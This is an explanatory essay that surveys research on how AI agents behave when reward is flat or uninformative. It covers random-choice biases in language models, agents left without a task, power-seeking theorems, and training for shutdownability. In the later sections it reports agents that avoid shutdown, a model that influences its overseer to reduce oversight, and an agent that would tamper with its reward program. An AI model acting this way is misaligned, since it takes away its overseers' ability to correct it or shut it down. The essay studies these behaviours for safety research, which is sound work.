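| 2.00 and 1.99 | 50.1% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 100% |
| 2.00 and 1.00 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 99.995% | Almost 100% | 100% |

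Tokens with equal scores are equally likely to be sampled at any temperature above zero. If two tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.99, their probabilities are about 50% each at temperature 1, but about 73% and 27% at temperature 0.01. The formula divides by the temperature, so it doesn't work at temperature 0. By convention, the sampler then takes the token with the highest score, however small the difference.

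A model that gives the same answer 100 times at temperature 0 may favor that answer strongly or by only 0.01. Sampling 100 answers at temperature 1 would easily distinguish the two cases.

### How rounding settles near-ties

Even at temperature 0, a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1.

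A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature 0. The calculations that produce a model's text normally give identical results when the whole batch is identical, so the variation doesn't usually come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation.

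Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. The next words gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. The answers diverged further after that, resulting in 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. When the engineers fixed the order in which the model's computation adds numbers, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it.

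Rounding can reverse the order of two scores only if they are nearly equal, so the scores for "Queens" and "New York City" must have been close at that point. The 992 to 8 split shows that rounding doesn't give each option an equal chance in a near-tie.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter a model's answers. In models that write out long reasoning, a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

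Rounding can also create exact ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.00 and 19.99 both become 20. At temperature 0, the software's tie-breaking rule then determines the choice, as it does for a greedy learner with equal value estimates.

### Coin flips and random numbers

To simulate a fair coin in one token, a model must give "heads" and "tails" equal scores, because the only randomness comes from the sampler. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o with 200 separate calls per task at temperature 1.

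| Request | Favourite answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |

If a single token decides the coin flip, 85% heads means the score for heads is 1.73 higher than the score for tails. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave about 70% heads. Telling GPT-4o not to pick 42 didn't remove its bias either, since it then picked 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families each had a favourite number between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

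GPT-4o did no better when the prompt stated the probabilities. It always answered A when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and always answered B when the probabilities were swapped. But when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. The model can therefore supply the probabilities for an ordinary random-number generator to sample from.

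Fine-tuning makes this bias worse. Jang and colleagues compared pretrained base models with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. In the fair-coin task, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave its more common side about 55% of the time, and the tuned version 91%. For Mistral-7B the figures were 61% and 84%, and the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same side.

They also averaged results over five tasks with different target probabilities. Their measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo 2 it was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after RLVR. Each stage after pretraining increased the error, and RLVR increased it least.

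More training alone doesn't explain this. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extra pretraining on other text, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. But the base models were poor samplers too, as all three failed both tasks with five unequal options.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in several languages. They switched off visible reasoning and repeated each task 50 times at temperature 1. The table shows how often the more common side of the coin came up.

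| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

In 50 flips, a fair coin would reach 64% or more on one side or the other about one time in 15, so chance could explain some of the smaller leans but not the large ones. The leans also change with the language of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost only tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. Such a lean evidently depends on the words of the request as well as on the options.

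Zheng and colleagues report that stronger models are worse at choosing randomly. The evidence is weak because it comes from only seven models, and especially because one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was far less random than the others on the text tasks.

### Equivalent tools

When a user asks for a random number, there is a correct distribution of answers. In most practical choices between equal options, nobody asks for randomness, so the model may always pick the same option without breaking any instruction.

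In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied such choices with online tools. They assembled ten sets of five tools, with all the tools in a set doing the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and wrote 100 requests for each set. Seven models, run at temperature 0.5, each chose a tool for every request after reasoning briefly. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool appeared once in each position.

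The table gives the total variation distance of the choices from an even split, first across tools and then across list positions. Always choosing the same tool, or always choosing the first position, would give 0.80 in the corresponding column.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards particular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
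| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

DeepSeek's 0.50 would mean choosing the first-listed tool about 70% of the time if the whole excess fell on that position.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that models with a strong preference for one tool usually had a weak preference for position, and vice versa. They infer that models choose by position when no tool stands out. But the five rotations would produce part of this pattern anyway, because a model that always picks the same tool picks each position equally often and so has no position bias.

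The tools did the same job but had different names and descriptions, which the models could use to choose between them. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. Scrambling the description of the most popular tool in each set shifted about 42% of Gemini's choices. Even so, a linear model with seven features of the tools explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity.

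Familiarity also affects which tool a model chooses. The researchers continued pretraining a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens filled with descriptions of one tool. That tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% a third of the way through and to 12.8% by the end. The final share was about twenty times the original but still below the 20% expected from an even split.

Higher temperatures reduced the bias only modestly. Larger models showed less of it than smaller ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues found the opposite effect of size for random choices. To reduce the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model list the suitable tools and a random-number generator choose among them.

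### Identical products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and promotional labels in 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product. They then estimated the separate effect of each feature on what the models bought.

The products were not identical, but the table shows the estimated share of purchases each position would get if they were, based on the position effects that Allouah and colleagues report. Without any bias, each position would get 12.5% of the purchases.

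| Model | Most favoured position | Share | Least favoured position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. The effect also persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list, so it doesn't come only from reading a picture of a web page. The preferred position can change abruptly, however. It switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release.

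Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. Each model saw two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and had to recommend "Left" or "Right". When neither pair had a marketing claim, all the models chose the first one almost every time.

They then gradually raised the first product's price to measure how much its position was worth. For the models that were highly sensitive to price, it was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%, and for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B more than 80%. So a model can almost always choose the first of two equal products and still switch when the second is a few percent cheaper.

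Position also has less influence when the products differ. Across all trials with marketing claims, GPT-4o chose the first product 56% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the claim had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B chose it about 97% of the time.

Buecheler and colleagues warn against reading a 50% share as indifference. If an experimenter swaps the order in half the trials, a model that always takes the first product will choose each product exactly half the time.

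### When order decides

Similar order effects appear when models choose between texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which a model judged pairs of texts such as product descriptions or film summaries. GPT-3.5 chose the first text least often, 11% of the time on one set of film summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B chose it most often, 92% of the time on one set of product descriptions. In the median run, swapping the two texts changed the model's choice in 40% of the pairs.

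A model that can't answer a multiple-choice question is in a similar situation, since it has no good reason to prefer one letter to another. The order of the options probably decides many of these answers too, but choices between texts or products are only indirect evidence of this, because they have no single right answer.

People are also sensitive to order. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and the people favoured early positions far more than most of the models did.

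### Feedback written into the prompt

A finished model can still react to reward if someone writes the reward into its prompt. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, receives a message such as "Your answer is correct", and then answers another question with the whole exchange in its prompt. Its parameters don't change, so the effect ends when the conversation does.

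A statement in the prompt that every answer is correct can affect what a finished language model writes next, because those words are part of its input. This differs from GRPO, where equal rewards cancel.

*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback based on the model's own most common answers instead of an answer key. For each test question, the method finds up to ten similar questions and has the model answer each one eight times. It treats the most common answer as correct, tells the model which of its answers match, and has it comment on each answer. The model then answers the test question eight times with this material in its prompt, and the most common answer is final.

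With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 55.3% on the AMC and from 7.9% to 18.7% on AIME 2024. More feedback did not always help. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AMC was below its starting value after six and ten questions. The researchers attribute this to interference from the growing prompt. Questions from an unrelated field helped less than similar ones.

Majority-vote feedback is spurious in the wide sense, but it is often right, so these gains are weak evidence of how a model responds to feedback that carries no information. The method also gives the model related worked examples and extra time to reason, and either could raise accuracy by itself. Replacing the verdicts with coin tosses and keeping everything else the same would separate these effects from the effect of the feedback.

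### Agents with no task

In all these experiments, the model still had to choose something. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task. Each agent could save notes to a memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Whenever an agent finished a response, a program restarted it with its earlier messages and thoughts in view. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three groups.

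| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, planned an experiment and wrote code for it, but had no way to run the code. A Gemini agent predicted that its next action would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead and logged the mismatch as an exciting discovery. A Claude Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus paradox and moved to the question of whether its own identity was a process.

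No agent stopped, because the program gave it no way to. The program also warned an agent when its reflections became too similar to earlier ones, but rarely had to within ten cycles.

Some models were strikingly consistent, but each model was run only three times. Most also ran at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike. Grok 4 still fell into a different group each time, even at temperature 0.

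Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model that began with a minimal prompt, such as one telling them that they had complete freedom. Nearly all the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the models' existence. In many, the copies went on to thank each other and discuss spiritual themes, and some conversations eventually dwindled to emoji or almost empty messages. Each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt, so a slight tendency towards a topic can grow from turn to turn.

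### A follow-up in which agents could stop

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four sets of files imitating the records of public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing up a budget. Agents could list, read and write files, create folders, run Python, or end the run with an action called "finish". The files contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision, but no one asked the agents to do it.

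The study tested ten models, most of them smaller than Szeider's, with three short prompts that left the task open: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." There were 1,800 runs in total, each of up to 50 turns, at temperature 0.7.

| Outcome | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote no file and continued to the turn or time limit | 80.3% |
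| Read at least five records, wrote no file and chose to finish | 2.7% |
| Wrote only empty or generic files | 6.3% |
| Wrote something specific that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

The agents in the first group mostly kept reading, although Kozachek and Srivastava call them "idle". Agents looked at the records in 97% of the open-ended runs. Across all runs, including those with a set task, agents spent 27% of turns on files they had already read.

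In about 19% of the open-ended runs, the agent produced a file or set itself a task. The share ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although more than half of Apertus's runs produced only filler. In one typical run, Llama spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders. Claude Sonnet 4 usually read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped.

Giving the agents realistic records led them to ask for instructions more often but hardly affected how often they began work. The agent wrote that it needed an instruction in 32% of the open-ended runs, compared with 1.2% of runs in an earlier experiment with the same models and an almost empty set of files. The share of runs that produced something was nearly the same in the earlier experiment, at 16%.

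### Does the set-up itself ask for activity?

An agent needs a prompt, a set of tools and a program that keeps calling it, and all three can push it to act. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that an agent's self-chosen goals always stay within limits set by its implementation or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives.

The objection is strong against Szeider's experiment. The system prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to "proactively choose what to explore". The program called each agent again after every response, so one that wrote "I have nothing to do" would soon have had to write again. The tools for taking notes and talking to an operator probably also encouraged reflection more than practical work.

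So the experiment can't show that models are active by nature. The prompt may explain why the agents did something, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 built projects while Claude Opus philosophised, because all six models received the same instructions.

Kozachek and Srivastava's design answers part of the objection, because the statement "You have no assigned task." contains no request for activity and any agent could have ended the run on its first turn. But the program required an action at every turn, and only one of the seven actions ended the run. A model with a slight tendency to read another file could keep doing so until the limit, even if it had no project in mind.

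They also tried a prompt that pointed to the files without naming a task: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Across the nine models they could compare directly, 19% of runs with this prompt produced something, compared with 17% for the open-ended prompts. When the prompt explicitly asked for a summary, 86% of runs across all ten models produced something. Only half of the runs with this request included reading the records, so many of the summaries came from agents that had not read them.

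A prompt can also discourage activity. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) began with a system prompt that described them as personal assistants with "no independent goals" and instructed them to stay silent when idle. After the researchers removed these instructions, spontaneous activity rose steeply. The researchers also changed other parts of the system during the same run, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the prompt.

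Claude Sonnet 4 was active in all three of its runs in Szeider's experiment, but in the follow-up it produced a file or a self-chosen task in only 32% of its open-ended runs with the public-service records. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since Szeider counted reflection as activity and had no category for an idle agent. The rest could come from the prompt, the tools or the chance to stop, which also differed between the experiments.

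## What do these results say about an agent that is indifferent?

An agent with no task can still prefer some activities to others, and so can a model trained on random reward. To draw conclusions about indifference, we need to keep three conditions apart:

- A training signal favours nothing, so every policy has the same expected reward.
- An agent values all its options equally, which is what indifference means.
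- An agent believes that nothing matters.

Uninformative reward, indifference between options, and the belief that nothing matters can each occur without the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its habit of answering in Python code when it was trained with zero reward. A robot that earns reward for reaching a maze's exit has an informative reward, but no reason to prefer one of two equally short routes. A person who is convinced that nothing matters may still order coffee rather than tea.

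Almost all the experiments on bandits, neural networks and GRPO concern the training signal. The tests with interchangeable tools and identical headphones come closer to indifference because the options were so alike, but they recorded only which options the models picked and didn't measure how the models valued them. No experiment gave an agent the belief that nothing matters.

### From flat reward to equal values

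Flat reward implies indifference only if an agent comes to value whatever its reward measures. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this assumption in 2022, on the grounds that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and the trained agent need not want the reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward comes, so training strengthens its tendency to pick up rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek it.

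If Turner is right, flat reward doesn't remove preferences that an agent already has. Suppose the robot learns by the plain policy gradient. When the person stops pressing the button, every update is zero, so the robot keeps picking up rubbish. If the person presses the button at random, the updates change the robot's habits by chance, but they don't push it towards valuing everything equally.

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. It is weaker for an agent that estimates the reward of each option and acts on the estimates. Suppose such an agent has learned that left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0, and the reward for left then drops to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for left falls by a tenth each time it tries left, and after 50 tries it is about 0.005. If the estimates count as the agent's values, flat reward has made it almost indifferent.

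Researchers and commentators disagree about how far the argument extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's claim, reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* points out that learning from feedback and acting on what one has learned are separate only in a system whose training has stopped, whereas people keep learning as they act. Turner has since accepted that a language model has already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about how to get it, but still doesn't expect reward to become such a model's main goal without deliberate training for it.

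Even if the critics are right, flat reward makes an agent indifferent only if the agent also wants nothing except reward and believes that none of its actions can affect the reward. An agent that wanted reward and saw a way to alter the program that assigns it would strongly prefer to do so.

### The belief that nothing matters

These results apply to an agent that believes nothing matters only if its beliefs about value determine its preferences. That is doubtful even for people, as the coffee drinker shows. It is even harder to judge for a language model, which can write that nothing matters and then carefully correct a user's code.

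To be indifferent, the agent would also have to be certain that nothing matters. Suppose it is 99% confident that nothing matters, but thinks there is a 1% chance that saving a life has a value of 100. If it weighs these possibilities by their probabilities, saving the life has an expected value of 1 and doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so it has a reason to save the life. Similarly, when reward is zero everywhere, even a small entropy bonus determines which policy is optimal.

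### Would it do nothing?

In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey values the piles equally but values starving much less, so standing still is the worst thing it can do. An agent that valued everything equally would have no reason either to move or to stand still.

Doing nothing is one of the agent's options, so an indifferent agent does nothing only if something selects that option. A programmer could write a rule that keeps the agent where it is unless some action has a higher value. A small penalty for every action would also keep the agent still, but the agent would then prefer doing nothing, so it would no longer be indifferent.

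The experiments give little support to the idea that agents without reward do nothing. In the DRIFT experiment, the actors' outputs started close to zero, about as near to doing nothing as that task allows, but the actors soon moved at full speed in one direction. Most of the language-model agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's study kept reading files until they ran out of turns, although they could have stopped at once. Neither result shows what an indifferent agent would do, since we don't know whether any of these agents was indifferent.

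### Picking without a preference

"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, examines how people select one of several things they value equally. According to Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, they say that a person chooses when differences in preference determine what the person takes, and picks when strictly indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans, and argues that such cases are pervasive.

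A person's pick can have a cause even if the person has no reason for it. A shopper may reach for the nearest can, and a psychologist might predict this correctly, although the shopper thinks that can is no better than the ones beside it. A language model's tendency to take the first product in a list may be similar. We can't tell from its choices alone, because a model that preferred the first product would choose the same way.

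Decision theorists tell these cases apart by making a small improvement, called a sweetening, to one option. An agent that is indifferent between two options should choose whichever one is improved. Some models that almost always took the first of two identical pairs of headphones switched when the second was a few per cent cheaper. By this test, they had at most a weak preference for the first position. The test doesn't work on a bandit learner that has locked into one option, because it can't discover that the other has improved without trying it.

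An indifferent agent doesn't have to pick evenly at random. A shopper who is indifferent between cans makes no mistake by always taking the leftmost one. Picking evenly requires a mechanism, such as a softmax with equal scores or a rule like UCB. Language models lack a reliable one, as GPT-4o showed by choosing heads 85% of the time. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from using a formal lottery such as a coin toss. To use a lottery, an agent must assign an outcome to each option and then follow the result, and valuing the options equally doesn't make it do so.

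### Would it carry on as before?

Many of the results fit the prediction that an indifferent agent will keep behaving as its earlier training disposed it to. Zero reward leaves a plain policy-gradient learner unchanged, a KL penalty pulls a language model back towards its reference policy, and a model that is no longer being trained keeps the probabilities it learned.

These systems keep behaving as before because nothing changes their policies, and that would be equally true if they had strong preferences. A chess program that has stopped learning still plays to win, so continuing as before is not evidence of indifference. A system that is still learning may not continue as before, since random reward can move its policy far from where it started.

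An indifferent agent could plausibly choose out of habit, since its existing dispositions can determine what it does when its values don't. Only someone who knows those dispositions could then predict its behaviour. If the agent has had no earlier training, its choice depends instead on its initial weights or on details of its code.

### Would it gather options or power?

The maximum occupancy agents kept their options open at zero reward, but entropy was their goal, so they don't show what an indifferent agent would do. A more general argument comes from theorems about power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Since an agent that has shut down has no further options, most reward functions also tend to favour avoiding shutdown. (Turner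 is the same researcher who made the argument about reward in 2022.)

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, considering every way of redistributing its rewards among the states, and counting how many of these arrangements strictly favour each action. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either shut down or go to a hall, from which it can settle in room A or room B. The table shows what happens when we distribute three rewards among shutdown, room A and room B.

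| Rewards to distribute | Different arrangements | Shutdown strictly better | Going on strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theorem requires only that at least as many arrangements strictly favour continuing as strictly favour shutdown. Under constant reward, both counts are zero, so this requirement is met, but so is its reverse. The theorem therefore predicts nothing about constant reward.

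*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result for one small environment, where at least three-quarters of the arrangements of any reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown. This count includes ties, such as constant reward, where avoiding shutdown and shutting down are both optimal.

The definition of power leads to the same conclusion. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the best average reward an agent can get from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power approaching 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If every state instead has the same reward c, then every state, including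 shutdown, has a power of c, so extra options have no value to the agent.

A constant reward function is also a special case. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome, at random. With three outcomes, every utility function is a point in a cube. The functions that value all outcomes equally form a diagonal line, which has no volume, so a claim can be true of most functions in the cube whether or not it is true of those on the line. In Tarsney's model, an agent whose best options are tied takes one of them, but which one is left unspecified.

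Whether a constant reward produces a tie also depends on how the environment handles shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends these results to trained agents, under several simplifying assumptions. In one of its proofs, an agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect another state's reward repeatedly by revisiting it. A constant positive reward would therefore give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, just as it gives an agent in a maze a reason to stay in the maze.

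*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier result about the opposite case, an agent that receives negative reward everywhere except in its shutdown state, where the reward is zero. If this agent knows its environment and acts optimally, it shuts down as soon as it can, so it isn't indifferent either.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent prevents the press if it prefers the outcome without a press, and causes the press if it prefers the outcome with one. An agent that values both outcomes equally meets neither condition, so this theorem also leaves its behavior undetermined.

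*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. This objection to power-seeking arguments concerns agents whose other goals restrain them. An indifferent agent has no goals for power to serve, so the argument for power-seeking fails at an earlier step, but the agent also has no goals to restrain it. If its habits happened to lead it towards power, its values would give it no reason to stop.

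### Training an agent to choose at random

One research programme trains agents to choose at random between some of their options, so that they will not resist shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) aims for an agent that has no preference about how long it runs before shutdown, but pursues its goals well however long that is.

They tested this in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row without remembering earlier runs, and its reward for a coin of value c is

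λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the largest coin value it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at first. The other factor lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen often.

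Suppose the agent has chosen a long run twice and is starting its third run. N is 2 for another long run and 0 for a short one, so the factor is 0.9 for the long run and 1.11 for the short one. The agent can't see this history, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time. If it collects the best coin in each of 64 runs, this policy earns about 67 on average, while always choosing the same length earns about 19.

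Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the choice of length, in bits, so an even split between two lengths scores 1. The agents trained with this reward averaged 0.99. The others averaged 0.20, which corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The first group learned to choose randomly because their reward was designed to produce random choice, and a flat reward would not have trained them to do so.

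The trained agents aren't indifferent in the usual sense either. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a short run with a coin of value 1 and a long run with a coin of value 1. If it were indifferent, raising the long run's coin to 2 should make it choose the long run every time. The new reward instead trains it to keep choosing at random, although it prefers the 2-coin to the 1-coin when both runs are long. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap: neither option is better, but they aren't equally good, so a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. (Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for separate grids, so they infer this pattern for a single agent.)

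Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, an agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities of different lengths. Under further assumptions, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to change these probabilities. Thornley and colleagues compare the agent to a customer who spins a wheel to determine the flavour of a free ice cream. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

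The argument depends on resistance having a downside for the agent, and Thornley and colleagues assume that it always does. They also assume that an agent chooses at random among options when it prefers no other option to them. If resistance had no downside, such an agent might resist some of the time.

### Tests on language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and a small Llama model. On 1,000 new prompts about collecting coins, the Llama model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. A version trained with an ordinary reward chose the long run every time. In a separate test with 100 prompts, the model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. The version trained with an ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the model trained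 with the method did so 47% of the time.

That drop is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to answer at random would also score close to 50%. *Towards shutdownable agents: generalizing stochastic choice*, a later account of the project, describes a better test on two models with eight billion parameters. Each prompt offers an option that makes a long run more likely. This option raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length of run.

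Suppose leaving shutdown alone gives equal chances of a short run scoring 10 and a long run scoring 100, for an average of 55. Influencing shutdown makes the long run 90% likely but lowers the scores to 8 and 90, for an average of 81.8. An agent that maximises its expected score will influence shutdown, while an agent that won't accept lower scores for both run lengths to make one of them more likely will leave it alone.

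| | Qwen3-8B, before → after training | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 → 0.487 | 0.789 → 0.502 |
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown at a cost | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest option | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

Random answering can't explain these results, since both models ended well below 50%. But the theory predicts that such agents never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and a probability of 0.30 is well above zero. The control tests also gave mixed results. When influencing shutdown didn't affect the score, Qwen showed no clear preference, as the theory predicts. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so gave a better score for every length of run, so it seems to have learned to avoid it more generally.

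Researchers disagree about how much this training reduces performance. Thornley and colleagues report that agents learn to collect coins about as quickly as with an ordinary reward, while Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem substantially reduce a model's performance. Part of the disagreement may come from how performance is measured. Thornley and colleagues compare each run with the best possible run of the same length. In their main grid, an agent that always takes the long run collects 3 per run, and one that chooses each length half the time averages 2.5. Both can get a perfect score on their measure, although the second collects a sixth less.

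### What an indifferent agent may do

Experiments can show which option an agent is likely to take, but not which one it ought to take. For example, GPT-4o nearly always picks 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, which doesn't show that 7 is a better choice than the other numbers.

Standard decision theory permits an agent to choose any option that is at least as good as every other. If the agent values everything equally, all its options qualify. It may do nothing, toss a coin, follow its habits or gather power, and its values give it no reason to choose one over another.

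Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. For example, the soup shopper can justify taking a can, because they want soup, and can justify not spending ten minutes comparing identical cans. But the shopper can't justify taking one can instead of the one beside it, and doesn't need to. An agent that is indifferent to everything can't justify even taking a can, because it values having soup and not having soup equally.

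The same reasoning applies to an agent that believes nothing matters. Its belief implies that inaction is no better than action, so the belief gives it no reason to do nothing, although people sometimes infer that it does.

An option can also be permissible by an agent's own values and still harm others. An indifferent robot that blocks a fire exit has no reason of its own to move, even though the people inside may need to get out. A designer who programs the robot to stand aside whenever it values its options equally is acting on a preference that the robot doesn't share.
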